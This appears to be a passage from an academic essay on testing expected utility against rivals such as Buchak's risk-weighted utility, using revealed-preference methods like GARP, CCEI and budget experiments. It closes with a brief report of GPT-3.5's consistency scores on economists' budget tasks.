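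This condition is comonotonic tradeoff consistency. Suppose that in one event, raising a payoff from $100 to $110 matters as much to an agent as raising it from $0 to $10. The condition requires the two increases to matter equally in every other event and option, as long as all the options are comonotonic. EU maximisers satisfy a stronger version that applies even when the options aren't comonotonic. When the options are comonotonic, an event has the same weight in both increases, so an observer can compare differences in utility without knowing the risk function. The trade-off method of measuring utility uses the same idea.

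REU maximisers do obey the sure-thing principle when changing the shared outcome doesn't change its rank among each option's outcomes. Suppose tickets 12–100 pay 5 million under both L3 and L4. The REU maximiser above now scores L3 at 1.9602 and L4 at 1.7921, so she prefers L3. If we raise the shared prize until its utility is 3, the scores become 2.7523 and 2.5842. The difference is still 0.1681, because the shared prize is the best outcome of both options before and after the change.

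Buchak shows that preferences satisfying the REU axioms determine one probability function, one risk function, and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. Enough choices will therefore distinguish an EU maximiser from an REU maximiser with any risk function other than r(p) = p, provided that the observer knows what the outcomes are and their values do not vary between states.

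### Large stakes and free information

Varying the stakes can also distinguish the two rules. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an EU maximiser would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse a flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. Agent A avoids this absurd result because she accepts the small bet once she has more than $551.25. Agent B refuses the small bet however rich he is, since he values it at −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5. But he accepts the large bet whenever the prize is more than $3,000, which no EU maximiser who always refused the small bet could do.

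Another test is to offer free information. Suppose the REU maximiser with the Allais preferences can find out whether the ticket is one of the first eleven before she chooses between L3 and L4. If it is, she will gamble, because she values a 10/11 chance of 5 million at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and a sure million at 1. If it is not, she gets a million either way. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing L3, which she values at 0.9901. She turns it down so that she can choose L4, which she values at 1, whereas an EU maximiser never has a reason to refuse free information.

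Rachael Briggs uses a similar case to argue that REU maximisers are irrational. In her reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak points out that the agent refuses the information only if she treats her later choice as beyond her present control. If she can make a plan and keep to it, she will accept the information and still take the sure million. An experimenter using this test would need to know whether the agent can plan in this way.

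### Credences that a risk function undoes

All these tests assume that the observer knows the agent's credences. If we drop this assumption and no longer require credences to be probabilities, an agent with a risk function can be indistinguishable from an EU maximiser. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows how to construct such an agent. The agent's credences are the EU maximiser's probabilities, transformed in any way that keeps their order and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, and its risk function reverses the transformation.

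A second party host could have a credence in each event that is the square root of the EU host's, and a risk function that squares those credences. Her caution about risk would exactly cancel her extra confidence, so she would score the garden at 6.6 and the hall at 5, just as the EU host does.

An attitude to risk can also be redescribed as a belief. B gives heads a weight of 0.25 when he bets on heads, and tails the same weight when he bets on tails. He may be sure that the coin is fair and dislike risk, or he may have a credence of only 0.25 in each side and no special attitude to risk. An economist would describe the second case with Choquet expected utility, which uses one non-additive function in place of both credences and a risk function. Buchak notes that REU is the special case in which this function depends only on the probabilities.

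Requiring credences to add up does not always solve the problem. The host's neighbour has credences of 0.5 in sun, 0.49 in drizzle and 0.01 in a storm. If his risk function has r(0.01) = 0.2, r(0.49) = 0.3, r(0.5) = 0.5, r(0.51) = 0.7 and r(0.99) = 0.8, every weather event has the same weight for him as for the host. He therefore makes the same choices about the party as she does, even though he thinks a storm is almost impossible.

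Elliott notes that expected utility and risk-weighted utility can give the same choices when there are finitely many states. Adding a lottery would distinguish the neighbour, who maximises risk-weighted utility, from the host, who maximises expected utility. If both believe that a ticket has a 1% chance of winning, the neighbour will give the prize a weight of 0.2, while the host will give it 0.01. But the observer then has to assume that the neighbour believes the stated chance.

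Elliott describes two ways to interpret the second host, who has square-root credences. On the standard interpretation, her credences differ from the EU host's and she has a real attitude to risk. On the other, her credences and risk function are two components of what EU theory treats as a single credence. Elliott says that even on this second interpretation, the square-root function captures only one component of the EU host's credence, so the two hosts' credence functions aren't equivalent on either interpretation.

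### Values that vary with the weather

Letting utilities vary from state to state gives an observer even less to go on. Take an EU maximiser with probabilities p and utilities u, and let q be any other probability function that gives each possible state a positive probability. For any outcome x in a state s,

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

We can therefore replace p with q and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s), and every option keeps its score. For the party host, we can exchange her credences in sun and a storm:

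| | Sun | Drizzle | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New credence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Utilities multiplied by | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |

The garden now scores 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.6, and the hall scores 0.2 × 12.5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The new host thinks a storm is the most likely weather, but she books the garden because she cares much more about what happens on sunny days.

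Savage's axioms allow an agent's utilities to be scaled differently in different states, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number keeps the outcomes in the same order. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that choices identify credences and utilities only as a pair. He quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a convention "not implied by the axioms". In an earlier paper, *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler represented preferences within Savage's framework using event-dependent utilities and non-unique probabilities, then offered an economic reason for selecting one probability function.

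Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies in 1990. In Baccelli's version, two currencies have the same value if an event E occurs, but if E does not occur, a unit of the first is worth half a unit of the second. Suppose a gambler is indifferent between betting on E and betting against it when the prize is in the first currency. She then prefers to bet against E when the prize is in the second, because that currency is worth more than the first if E does not occur. If we assume that the first currency has the same value to her whether or not E occurs, her credence in E is 1/2. If we assume this of the second currency instead, her credence is 1/3. Her choices do not show which assumption is correct.

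Some decision theorists conclude that choices can reveal credences only if the agent can influence which state occurs. If the host could pay to make sun more likely, the amount she paid would be evidence of how much more she valued the outcomes of sunny days. Others, such as Robert Nau, would rely on what people report about their beliefs instead of on their choices. Baccelli argues that influence over the states can be enough to identify credences but isn't necessary. He also argues that, under certain assumptions, this problem affects EU more than its rivals.

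The party example shows why a rule like Buchak's might be less exposed. For the REU host with r(p) = p², the hall is safe and scores 5. If we change her credences and rescale her utilities as in the table, the hall yields 12.5, 5 or 2 depending on the weather. Its score falls to 3.05 because her rule penalises the risk that rescaling introduced.

### Putting the risk into the outcomes

A defender of EU can also deny that people with the Allais preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who gets nothing from L3 has passed up a guaranteed million and may regret it, while someone who gets nothing from L1 had no such option. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the algebra above no longer produces a contradiction.

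With the utilities of 0, 1 and 2, however, "nothing, with regret" must have a utility below −9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as a million dollars is good. It also seems possible to dislike risk without fearing regret. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near the end of life who faces the Allais choices. The draw will happen after her death, the money will go to her children, and they may never learn what she chose. She could still prefer L4 to L3. On this view, the outcome should include the fact that she took an avoidable risk, whether or not anyone feels bad about it.

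Philosophers have tried to make this strategy systematic. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson let the desirability of an outcome depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Pettigrew goes further, arguing that EU can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's theory can. He pairs each outcome with the option that produced it and gives the pair a new utility, which he calls utility*. This is the outcome's contribution to the option's REU divided by the outcome's probability.

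Consider Agent B's REU for a coin flip that pays 100 or 25. The 100 contributes 0.25 × 100 = 25, and dividing this by the prize's probability gives a utility* of 25/0.5 = 50. The 25 contributes 0.75 × 25 = 18.75, which gives a utility* of 18.75/0.5 = 37.5. The lottery's expected utility* is therefore 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 37.5 = 43.75, the same as its REU. The two are equal for every option, so Pettigrew can keep EU as the standard of rationality and agree with Buchak about which preferences are rational.

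Buchak had argued that no redescription of this kind could work. If we describe outcomes as finely as we like and don't constrain their utilities, the agent's preferences fit any probability function. If we do constrain the utilities, she thought, we can't assign them consistently. For example, when an option has two equally good outcomes, either could come first in the order from worst to best, and each order gives the outcomes different new utilities. Pettigrew avoids this problem by adding up the contributions of equally good outcomes before dividing by their total probability, and Buchak accepts that this answers her objection.

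Her new objection is that utility* does not measure how good anything is. She considers an option whose outcomes have utilities 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, with r(p) = p². As EU theory allows, she then moves the zero point of the original utilities:

| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Utility* (worst, middle, best) |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 |
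| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 |

The best outcome has the lowest utility* in the top row and the highest in the bottom row, although the agent's preferences between options are the same throughout. If there is any fact about how she ranks these finely described outcomes, utility* cannot represent it. Buchak thinks credences, utilities and the risk function each correspond to a recognisable feature of preferences, whereas utility* is "a muddle of two of these".

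This is a good objection to treating utility* as a measure of what the agent wants. But it does not let an observer test Pettigrew's description, because an option's expected utility* always equals its REU. An observer also cannot offer the finely described outcomes separately, because nobody can receive "25 from a lottery that might have paid 100" as a sure thing.

Buchak also discusses Pettigrew's argument for EU from the accuracy of estimates, with a small example. A bet on heads gives 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads, a bet on tails gives 100 if it lands tails, and not betting gives 50. An EU maximiser values all three options at 50. An REU maximiser with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, the squared errors in the EU maximiser's values add up to 5,000, and those in the REU maximiser's values add up to 6,250.

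Buchak replies that an REU maximiser will not accept this way of adding up errors, because such an agent cares more about getting the value of bad outcomes right. More fundamentally, she argues that decision theory needs a ranking of options, and that an option's REU was never meant to estimate how the option will turn out. She concedes that her theory has a drawback, since we can no longer see an REU maximiser as simply trying to estimate values accurately.

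### What expected utility predicts if outcomes can include anything

If we can redescribe outcomes without limit, every pattern of choices is consistent with EU. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. We can say that she distinguishes "A when B was available" from "A when C was available" and values them differently. We can even suppose that she has a basic desire to make exactly the choices she makes, in which case she maximises expected utility whatever she does.

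*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defends this permissive view. Many respectable scientific theories make predictions only together with background assumptions, and we often have good evidence about what people believe and want. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess championship want to win and know where the pieces are. If a player made a move that she knew would lose at once, this would be evidence against the combination of EU and those assumptions.

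The defence seems right, but it means that what EU rules out depends on evidence from outside the choices. Economists usually assume that utility depends only on material goods such as money, and under that assumption EU rules out the Allais preferences. An experimenter who offers a language model tokens makes the same assumption, but there is less independent evidence about a language model's goals than about a chess player's.

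Permissive redescription also interferes with measuring utility. The textbook uses an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child, because that is fairer. If fairness matters to her, the outcome of giving the treat directly to her daughter must include the fact that no chance process was involved. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would measure the utility of this outcome by offering her a lottery that yields it, but a lottery is a chance process, so no lottery can yield it. A defender of EU who explains her choice by redescription therefore can't use the standard method to measure her utilities.

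### Three classes of rival

The rivals to EU fall into three classes, according to what an observer would need in order to detect them:

| Class of rival | Examples | What would separate them from EU |
|---|---|---|
| Inseparable by choice | The affine and multiplicative rules; EU² with matching credences and utilities | No choices, however many the agent makes |
| Separable with independent evidence | Non-additive credences that a risk function undoes; state-dependent utilities; outcomes that include risk | Choices together with evidence about the agent's credences, or about which outcomes she distinguishes and whether their values vary between states |
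| Separable by the right menu | REU with r(p) = p², when credences are known and outcomes are fixed | Lotteries with two prizes, the Allais choices for some utilities, or bets at different stakes |

How an observer should classify an agent depends on what the observer can justifiably assume. If the prizes are only sums of money and B believes the stated odds, his three indifferences rule out expected utility. If B may value 25 from a lottery differently from a sure 25, the indifferences don't rule it out, and an observer would need evidence of whether he values them differently before ruling out expected utility.

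## What budget-choice tests can reject

Most choices in the last section were between two options. Economists often ask a subject to divide a budget instead, because her choice then shows that she ranks one option at least as high as everything else she could have afforded. A typical experiment has two or three states, and for each state a security that pays one token if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. With two states, a subject who buys 2 units of the first security and 4 of the second, written (2, 4), gets 2 tokens in the first state and 4 in the second. Buying equal amounts is safe because the payout is the same in either state, while buying mostly one security is a gamble.

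### Afriat's theorem and the GARP check

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function over bundles exactly when the purchases satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). The check has three steps:

1. For each purchase, find which of her other purchases the investor could have afforded instead. She likes the bundle she bought at least as much as each of these.
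2. Join the comparisons into chains. If she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then she likes x at least as much as z.
3. Look for contradictions. If a chain shows that she likes x at least as much as y, then x must not have cost less than y when she bought y.

Suppose the investor buys (2, 4) for 10 at prices (1, 2), when she could have bought (4, 2) for 8. At prices (2, 1), she buys (4, 2) for 10, when she could have bought (2, 4) for 8. In each case she passes up a cheaper bundle that she buys in the other case, so her purchases violate GARP.

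Afriat also showed how to run the check with linear inequalities. We look for a utility level u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for how much an extra unit of money was worth to the investor at the time. Her two purchases require

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (8 − 10)

u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 10)

Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When a solution exists, we can build a utility function from it, although many other utility functions fit the same purchases.

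People almost always make some mistakes, so economists also measure how badly the data fail the test. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest fraction e for which multiplying every budget by e removes the contradictions. In this example, each rejected bundle costs 8 out of a budget of 10. If e is above 0.8, each still costs less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, each costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. The CCEI is therefore 0.8, which we can read as the investor wasting up to 20% of her money.

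Andrews points out that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the second purchase had been (4, 3), at a cost of 11. This bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, so the first purchase implies that (2, 4) is at least as good as (4, 3). The second purchase implies that (4, 3) is strictly better, because (2, 4) cost only 8 at the second prices. But shrinking the first budget by any amount makes (4, 3) unaffordable and removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the subject spends her whole budget.

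### One purchase that passes GARP and contradicts EU

The first purchase alone, (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), passes GARP because a violation requires at least two purchases.

But the purchase contradicts EU if the investor knows that the two states are equally likely. The bundle (4, 2) offers the same chances of the same payments and costs 8. With the 2 she saves, she could buy another unit of the second security and hold (4, 3), which guarantees at least 3 tokens instead of 2 and offers the same chance of 4. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some amount. Neither an EU maximiser nor an REU maximiser will buy a dominated bundle if she prefers more tokens to fewer. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues use a purchase of this kind in *Ever Since Allais* (2025) to show that passing GARP is a weak requirement.

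If nobody has told her the odds, the same purchase fits EU. An EU maximiser with logarithmic utility spends a share of her budget on each security equal to her credence in its state. The investor spent 8 of her 10 on the second security, as she would if her credence in the second state were 0.8. The purchase also fits REU with logarithmic utility and r(p) = p² if her credence in the second state is about 0.89, since squaring that gives the better outcome a weight of 0.8. So we can reject both rules or neither, depending on what we assume about her credences.

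### Testing for subjective expected utility

With more purchases, we can reject EU without knowing the credences. Suppose the investor buys (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), as before, and later, with more money, spends 50 on (20, 10) at prices (2, 1). These purchases pass GARP, because she could not have afforded (20, 10) the first time, when it would have cost 40.

But no risk-averse EU maximiser would make both purchases. In the first, she bought more of the second security although it cost twice as much. An extra token is worth no more to her when she already has 4 than when she has 2, so she must have thought the second state at least twice as likely as the first. By the same reasoning, the later purchase implies that she thought the first state at least twice as likely as the second.

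*Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) turns this reasoning into an exact test. It proves that a finite set of purchases fits EU, with some credences and a concave utility function over money, if and only if the purchases satisfy an axiom about prices. (With a concave utility function, each additional token is worth no more than the one before, so the agent is not risk-seeking.) To apply the axiom, we pair up amounts that the investor bought, with the larger amount on the left of each pair. Each state must appear as often on the left as on the right, and so must each purchase. For each pair, we divide the price of the security on the left by the price of the one on the right. The axiom requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every set of pairs that meets these conditions.

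To see why, suppose an EU maximiser with a smooth utility function buys some of every security. She stops buying each one when

credence in the state × value of one more token there = λ × price

The price ratio for each pair therefore depends on two credences, two λs and the values of an extra token at the two amounts. When we multiply the ratios, the credences cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the purchases balance. This leaves, for each pair, the value of an extra token at the larger amount divided by its value at the smaller amount. None of these fractions exceeds 1, so their product can't either. For the investor's two purchases, we can pair 4 with 2 and 20 with 10. Each pair has a price ratio of 2, so the product is 4 and the purchases fail the test.

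REU cannot explain the two purchases either, so this result does not favour it. If the second state is at least as likely as the first, (10, 20) is at least as good as (20, 10) and cost 10 less. If the first state is more likely, (4, 2) is better than (2, 4) and cost 2 less. At least one purchase was therefore dominated, whatever fixed credences she had. In the supplement to their paper, Echenique and Saito show that agents who follow well-known rivals to EU can also violate the axiom, so a failure does not show which rival, if any, the agent follows.

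Utilities that vary between states can explain both purchases. Suppose the investor thinks the states are equally likely. In the first state, an extra token is worth 1 to her when she has 2 tokens and 0.8 when she has 20. In the second, it is worth 2 when she has 4 and 0.4 when she has 10. She then makes both purchases. Her utilities might take this form if she would urgently need a few tokens in the second state but have little use for more. Echenique and Saito have a weaker axiom that allows utilities to vary in this way. Andrews believes nobody has yet applied the original axiom to a language model. An evaluator who did so would be testing EU together with the assumption that tokens are worth the same in every state.

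Human subjects often fail the test of expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most subjects' purchases fitted some utility function. The subjects also reacted to price changes in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not to the degree it requires. Under a rival rule, maxmin expected utility, the agent considers several probability functions and scores each option by its lowest expected utility among them. This rule did not explain the purchases any better.

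### Testing expected utility and its rivals when the odds are known

Echenique and Saito's test assumes that the agent is not risk-seeking, which EU does not require. *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) introduced a method called Generalized Restriction of Infinite Domains (GRID), which does not make this assumption. A budget contains infinitely many bundles, but GRID needs to compare only a finite grid of them, in which each amount is either zero or one that the subject bought.

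For the purchase of (2, 4) at prices (1, 2), the amounts are 0, 2 and 4, so the grid has nine bundles. The investor could have afforded all of them except (4, 4), which costs 12, more than the 10 spent. With equally likely states, the chosen bundle must satisfy u(2) + u(4) ≥ u(x₁) + u(x₂) for every affordable bundle on the grid, and the inequality must be strict for bundles that cost less than 10. The bundle (4, 2) costs 8, so we need u(2) + u(4) > u(4) + u(2), which no utility function satisfies. Each further purchase adds inequalities, and a computer can check whether any values of u satisfy them all.

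The same grid can test rules other than EU if we replace the formula on each side of the inequalities. Polisson and colleagues applied it to rank-dependent utility, which has the same formula as REU when the agent adopts the stated probabilities. They also applied it to disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes below the lottery's certainty equivalent. In an early version of the work, Polisson, Quah and Renou found that more than half of the subjects whose choices fitted some utility function also fitted EU and disappointment aversion.

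Many subjects passed the tests for two different rules. This can happen because expected utility is a special case of disappointment aversion, or because the budgets an experimenter offers make the tests easy to pass.

### What risk-weighted utility predicts with two states

Some budgets separate EU from REU sharply. Agent A (EU with square-root utility) and Agent B (REU with r(p) = p² and utility equal to the number of tokens) ranked all single-prize lotteries the same way. But when each has 12 to spend at prices (1, 2), with two equally likely states, Agent A buys (8, 2) and Agent B buys (4, 4).

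If B holds equal amounts of the two securities, he can sell one unit of the more expensive one and buy k units of the cheaper one, where k is the higher price divided by the lower. This lowers his worst outcome by 1 and raises his best outcome by k. The best outcome has weight r(0.5) = 0.25 and the worst has weight 0.75, so the trade gains 0.25k and loses 0.75. He makes it only if k is more than 3, which means he buys equal amounts at every price ratio from one third to three. Any REU maximiser with r(0.5) = 0.25 and a concave utility function does the same. An EU maximiser with a smooth utility function buys equal amounts only when the prices are equal.

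An EU maximiser can imitate this behaviour if her utility function has a kink. Suppose each token up to the fourth adds 1 to her utility and each further token adds 1/3. She will then buy (4, 4) from any budget that exactly covers it, as long as neither security costs more than three times as much as the other. She needs another kink at 5 to buy (5, 5) from larger budgets as well. We can always add enough kinks to explain a finite set of safe purchases, so such purchases alone can never reject EU.

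Unequal purchases limit how many kinks we can add to an EU maximiser's utility function. Consider an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² and logarithmic utility. At prices (1, 4) and with a budget of 160, she buys (40, 30). A risk-averse EU maximiser would buy the same amounts only if an extra token were worth four times as much to her when she has 30 as when she has 40. At prices (1, 2), the REU maximiser buys equal amounts, and with budgets of 96, 102 and 108 she buys 32, 34 and 36 of each. The EU maximiser would match these purchases only if her utility function had a kink at each of the three amounts that at least halved the value of an extra token. Together, the three kinks would make an extra token worth at least eight times as much at 30 as at 40, which contradicts the factor of four. So no concave utility function fits all four purchases, although for any three of them there is one that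 does.

Even these four purchases would not show that she follows Buchak's rule. Dembo and colleagues point out that rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion reduce to the same formula when there are two equally likely states. The lower of two outcomes is both ranked last and below the certainty equivalent, so either rule can give it the same extra weight.

### Fifty budgets with three states

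To get a harder test, Dembo and colleagues used three equally likely states. They gave 168 undergraduates in California 50 budgets each and told them that the states were equally likely. Each budget appeared as a three-dimensional graph, and the subjects clicked on it to choose a bundle. A computer drew the prices at random and, at the end, picked one of the 50 rounds to pay out in dollars.

Tests with three states can separate rules that tests with two states cannot. If r(p) = p², the worst, middle and best outcomes have weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. An REU maximiser with concave utility will therefore buy equal amounts of the two cheapest securities if their prices differ by a factor of three or less, and equal amounts of the two most expensive if their prices differ by a factor of 5/3 or less. One subject often showed this kind of pattern, buying equal amounts of two securities and a different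 amount of the third. Dembo and colleagues found that this subject's purchases did not fit EU but could fit rank-dependent utility. Other subjects' purchases came close to EU in different ways. One bought nearly equal amounts of everything, one put almost everything into the cheapest security, and one spent about the same amount on each security, as logarithmic utility predicts.

The researchers used simulated subjects to measure the test's power, its ability to detect choices that don't come from EU. The simulated subjects chose at random, except that their purchases had to fit some utility function that respects stochastic dominance. The researchers then calculated each subject's CCEI for EU, the largest fraction to which the budgets can be scaled down with the purchases still consistent with maximising EU. Although the simulated subjects were not following EU, more than 80% of them scored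 above 0.9 with two states, and just over 20% did with three. A score of 0.9 on two-state budgets is therefore very weak evidence that a subject maximises expected utility.

For the human subjects, they calculated the same index for three increasingly strict standards:

| The purchases fit | Subjects with a perfect score | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function (GARP) | 16.1% | 63.1% |
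| A utility function that respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Because the three scores use the same scale, comparing them shows where each subject departs from EU. REU and most other well-known rivals respect stochastic dominance and include EU as a special case, so their scores must lie between the dominance score and the EU score. These averaged 0.875 and 0.852, and were identical for 65 of the 168 subjects. For 143 subjects, the dominance score fell further below a perfect score than the EU score fell below the dominance score. Replacing EU with a rule like Buchak's could therefore improve the fit only slightly for most people, because most of their departures from EU also violate Buchak's rule.

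Nobody's purchases fitted EU exactly, but the human subjects came closer to it than one would expect from people who merely avoid dominated bundles. Among subjects with dominance scores above 0.95, the first shortfall was larger than the second for 65.5% of the human subjects but only 4.2% of the simulated ones. This provides some support for the view that the human subjects are EU maximisers who make mistakes. But the researchers suggest other explanations, such as simplifying habits that leave people considering only some of the affordable bundles, or preferences that shift with the budget.

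The third state also allows a test of whether intransitive preferences explain the GARP violations. With two securities, any subject who violates GARP has made two purchases that directly contradict each other. With three, a chain of purchases can be contradictory even if no two of them are, as might happen with someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. But all 141 subjects who violated GARP made at least two purchases that directly contradicted each other, so theories that allow intransitive preferences, such as regret theory, cannot fully explain their choices.

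These results seem to conflict with decades of experiments in which people made the Allais choices. Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 such experiments by Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, who called the Allais paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The paradox appears mainly when the lotteries involve small probabilities or large, hypothetical prizes. A budget experiment with equally likely states and modest real payments has neither feature, so its results may not apply to a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning millions.

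### When preferences vary at random

The CCEI treats every inconsistency as a waste of money. Another approach is to suppose that the agent's preferences vary from one occasion to the next, and to study how often she chooses each option. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that if all these preferences obey EU, the frequencies of her choices from every possible menu of lotteries determine how common each preference is.

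Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows that this fails for other rules. One of his examples uses weighted utility, a rule that multiplies each outcome's probability by a further weight and then takes the average. The worst, middle and best prizes have utilities 0, ½ and 1. One preference gives the middle prize a weight of ½ and the other gives it a weight of 2, while the other two prizes have a weight of 1. Consider two menus:

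| Menu | Options | Choice if the middle prize has weight ½ | Choice if it has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lotteries | *a*: 50% best, 50% middle; *b*: 75% best, 25% worst | *a* (0.83 against 0.75) | *b* (0.67 against 0.75) |
| Bad lotteries | *c*: 50% middle, 50% worst; *d*: 25% best, 75% worst | *d* (0.17 against 0.25) | *c* (0.33 against 0.25) |

An agent who has each preference half the time will choose each option half the time. A second agent has two hybrid preferences, each half the time. One hybrid uses a weight of ½ for lotteries at least as good as the middle prize and a weight of 2 for worse ones, and the other does the reverse. She will also choose each option half the time. Lin proves that the two agents have the same choice frequencies on every menu, although they share no preference.

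An observer could distinguish the two agents by looking at the pair of choices each makes from the two menus. The first agent sometimes chooses *a* and *d* and sometimes *b* and *c*, while the second chooses either *a* and *c* or *b* and *d*. This works only if the agent has the same preference for both choices. If a language model's preferences vary between conversations, asking it about the two menus in separate conversations will not reveal the difference.

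Lin also finds choice frequencies that fit both EU and a rival. With three prizes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle, and an EU preference is a direction in which lotteries get better. Suppose every direction is equally likely. If an agent chooses among lotteries p, q and r, and α is the angle at p in the triangle they form, she chooses p with probability

½ × (1 − α/180°)

Lin constructs a random mixture of weighted-utility preferences that gives exactly the same probabilities as a mixture of expected-utility preferences, although none of the weighted-utility preferences obeys expected utility. He notes that a population can therefore look like a mixture of expected-utility maximisers when it contains none.

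This result depends on allowing preferences to rank the prizes in any order. For three prizes, Lin argues that if everyone follows weighted utility and respects stochastic dominance, choice frequencies do identify how common each preference is. Respecting dominance is a natural assumption for money or tokens, but an observer must still assume that weighted utility is the right family of rules. The hybrid preferences also respect dominance but fall outside that family.

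### Noise that looks like a risk function

Random mistakes cause a different problem, because they can make an EU maximiser appear to violate EU systematically. Suppose she chooses between a sure 30 tokens and an 80% chance of 40, and then between a 25% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of 40. The second pair divides both probabilities by four. Many people take the sure 30 in the first pair and the 20% chance of 40 in the second, which is called the common-ratio effect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four but doesn't change its sign, so an EU maximiser who makes no mistakes never reverses a strict preference.

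Suppose an expected-utility (EU) maximizer chooses with noise, following the softmax formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. If the expected utility of a sure 30 exceeds that of the alternative by twice the temperature, she takes the sure option 88% of the time. In the second pair, the chances of winning are a quarter as large, so the difference falls to half the temperature and she takes the 25% chance of 30 only 62% of the time. If her mistakes are independent, she shows the common-ratio effect in 33% of trials, choosing the sure 30 in the first pair but not the 25% chance of 30 in the second. She shows the opposite pattern in only 7%. An observer who expected random mistakes to be equally common in both directions would wrongly conclude that her preferences violate EU.

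The error would be worse if the observer then took this as evidence for a squared risk function. When r(p) = p², dividing both probabilities by four multiplies both options' values by 1/16, so an REU maximiser who makes no mistakes doesn't show the common-ratio effect either. A better test is whether she takes the 20% chance of 40 more than half the time after preferring the sure 30. Noise of this kind can bring her choices close to even odds but cannot reverse which option she chooses more often.

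Noise can also hide a real violation. The REU maximiser with the usual Allais preferences scores L1 at 0.02 and L2 at 0.0121, and scores L4 at 1 and L3 at 0.9901. If her choices have a temperature of 0.1, she makes the usual pair of choices in 27% of trials and the opposite pair in 23%. An EU maximiser with the same utilities and noise would make each pair in 21% of trials. An observer would need about a thousand trials of both choices to tell the REU maximiser's asymmetry from chance.

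Researchers can try to distinguish decision rules by comparing people with simulated agents that combine a rule with a particular kind of noise. Dembo and colleagues report that Ellis, Kariv and Ozbay used the three-state budgets to simulate both noisy EU maximisers and agents who followed rank-dependent utility exactly. They concluded that people did not combine systematic departures from EU with frequent random violations of dominance. They also found that EU captured 85.1% of the predictable variation in subjects' purchases, while its rivals captured 85.2%.

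### A library of simple rules

Both EU and REU maximisers weigh every outcome of every option. A person might instead use a simple rule, such as picking the option with the better worst case. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, examined how well a few such rules can account for risky choices. His library has eight:

- Three rules compare the options' worst, best or most likely outcomes.
- Three others draw on theories of salience, regret and disappointment. The salience rule, for example, attends to the payoffs that contrast most.
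- The remaining two always pick the option on the left or always pick the one on the right.

Seror assigns each of a subject's choices to a rule consistent with it, and tries to use as few rules as possible. He squares each rule's share of the choices and adds up the squares to get an index. The index is 1 if a single rule accounts for every choice, and lower if it takes many rules to account for them. Suppose a subject picks the left option 60% of the time. Using only the left and right rules gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is the lowest index she could have. If the salience rule accounts for 70% of her choices and the rest are all on the left, the index rises to at least 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

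In the largest dataset, 686 subjects made an average of 517 choices each. The mean index was 0.545, and the left and right rules alone would have given 0.517. To test whether ordinary noise could explain the difference, Seror fitted several models to each subject and simulated 500 new sets of choices from each fitted model. For 57.0% of the subjects, the real index was too high for noisy EU to explain, at the 1% significance level. The figure was 52.9% for a version of cumulative prospect theory that uses the same formula as REU, with a power utility function and a one-parameter risk function. Adding a risk function therefore helped with only a few of the subjects whom EU could not explain.

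Seror says that his index shows how compactly the simple rules can describe the choices, but not that subjects use them. His test rejects a utility rule and a noise model jointly, so subjects might still follow EU or REU but make mistakes that are not independent. The size of the effect also depends on the experiment. In two other datasets, the index was only 0.006 and 0.015 above its minimum. When Seror varied which lottery problems appeared in the simulations for the largest dataset, the share of subjects who rejected prospect theory at the 5% level fell from 61.5% to 22.7%.

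## Choice experiments on language models

In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budget tasks like those economists give people. The model divided money between two goods in tasks about risk, payments over time, sharing with others, and food. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments.

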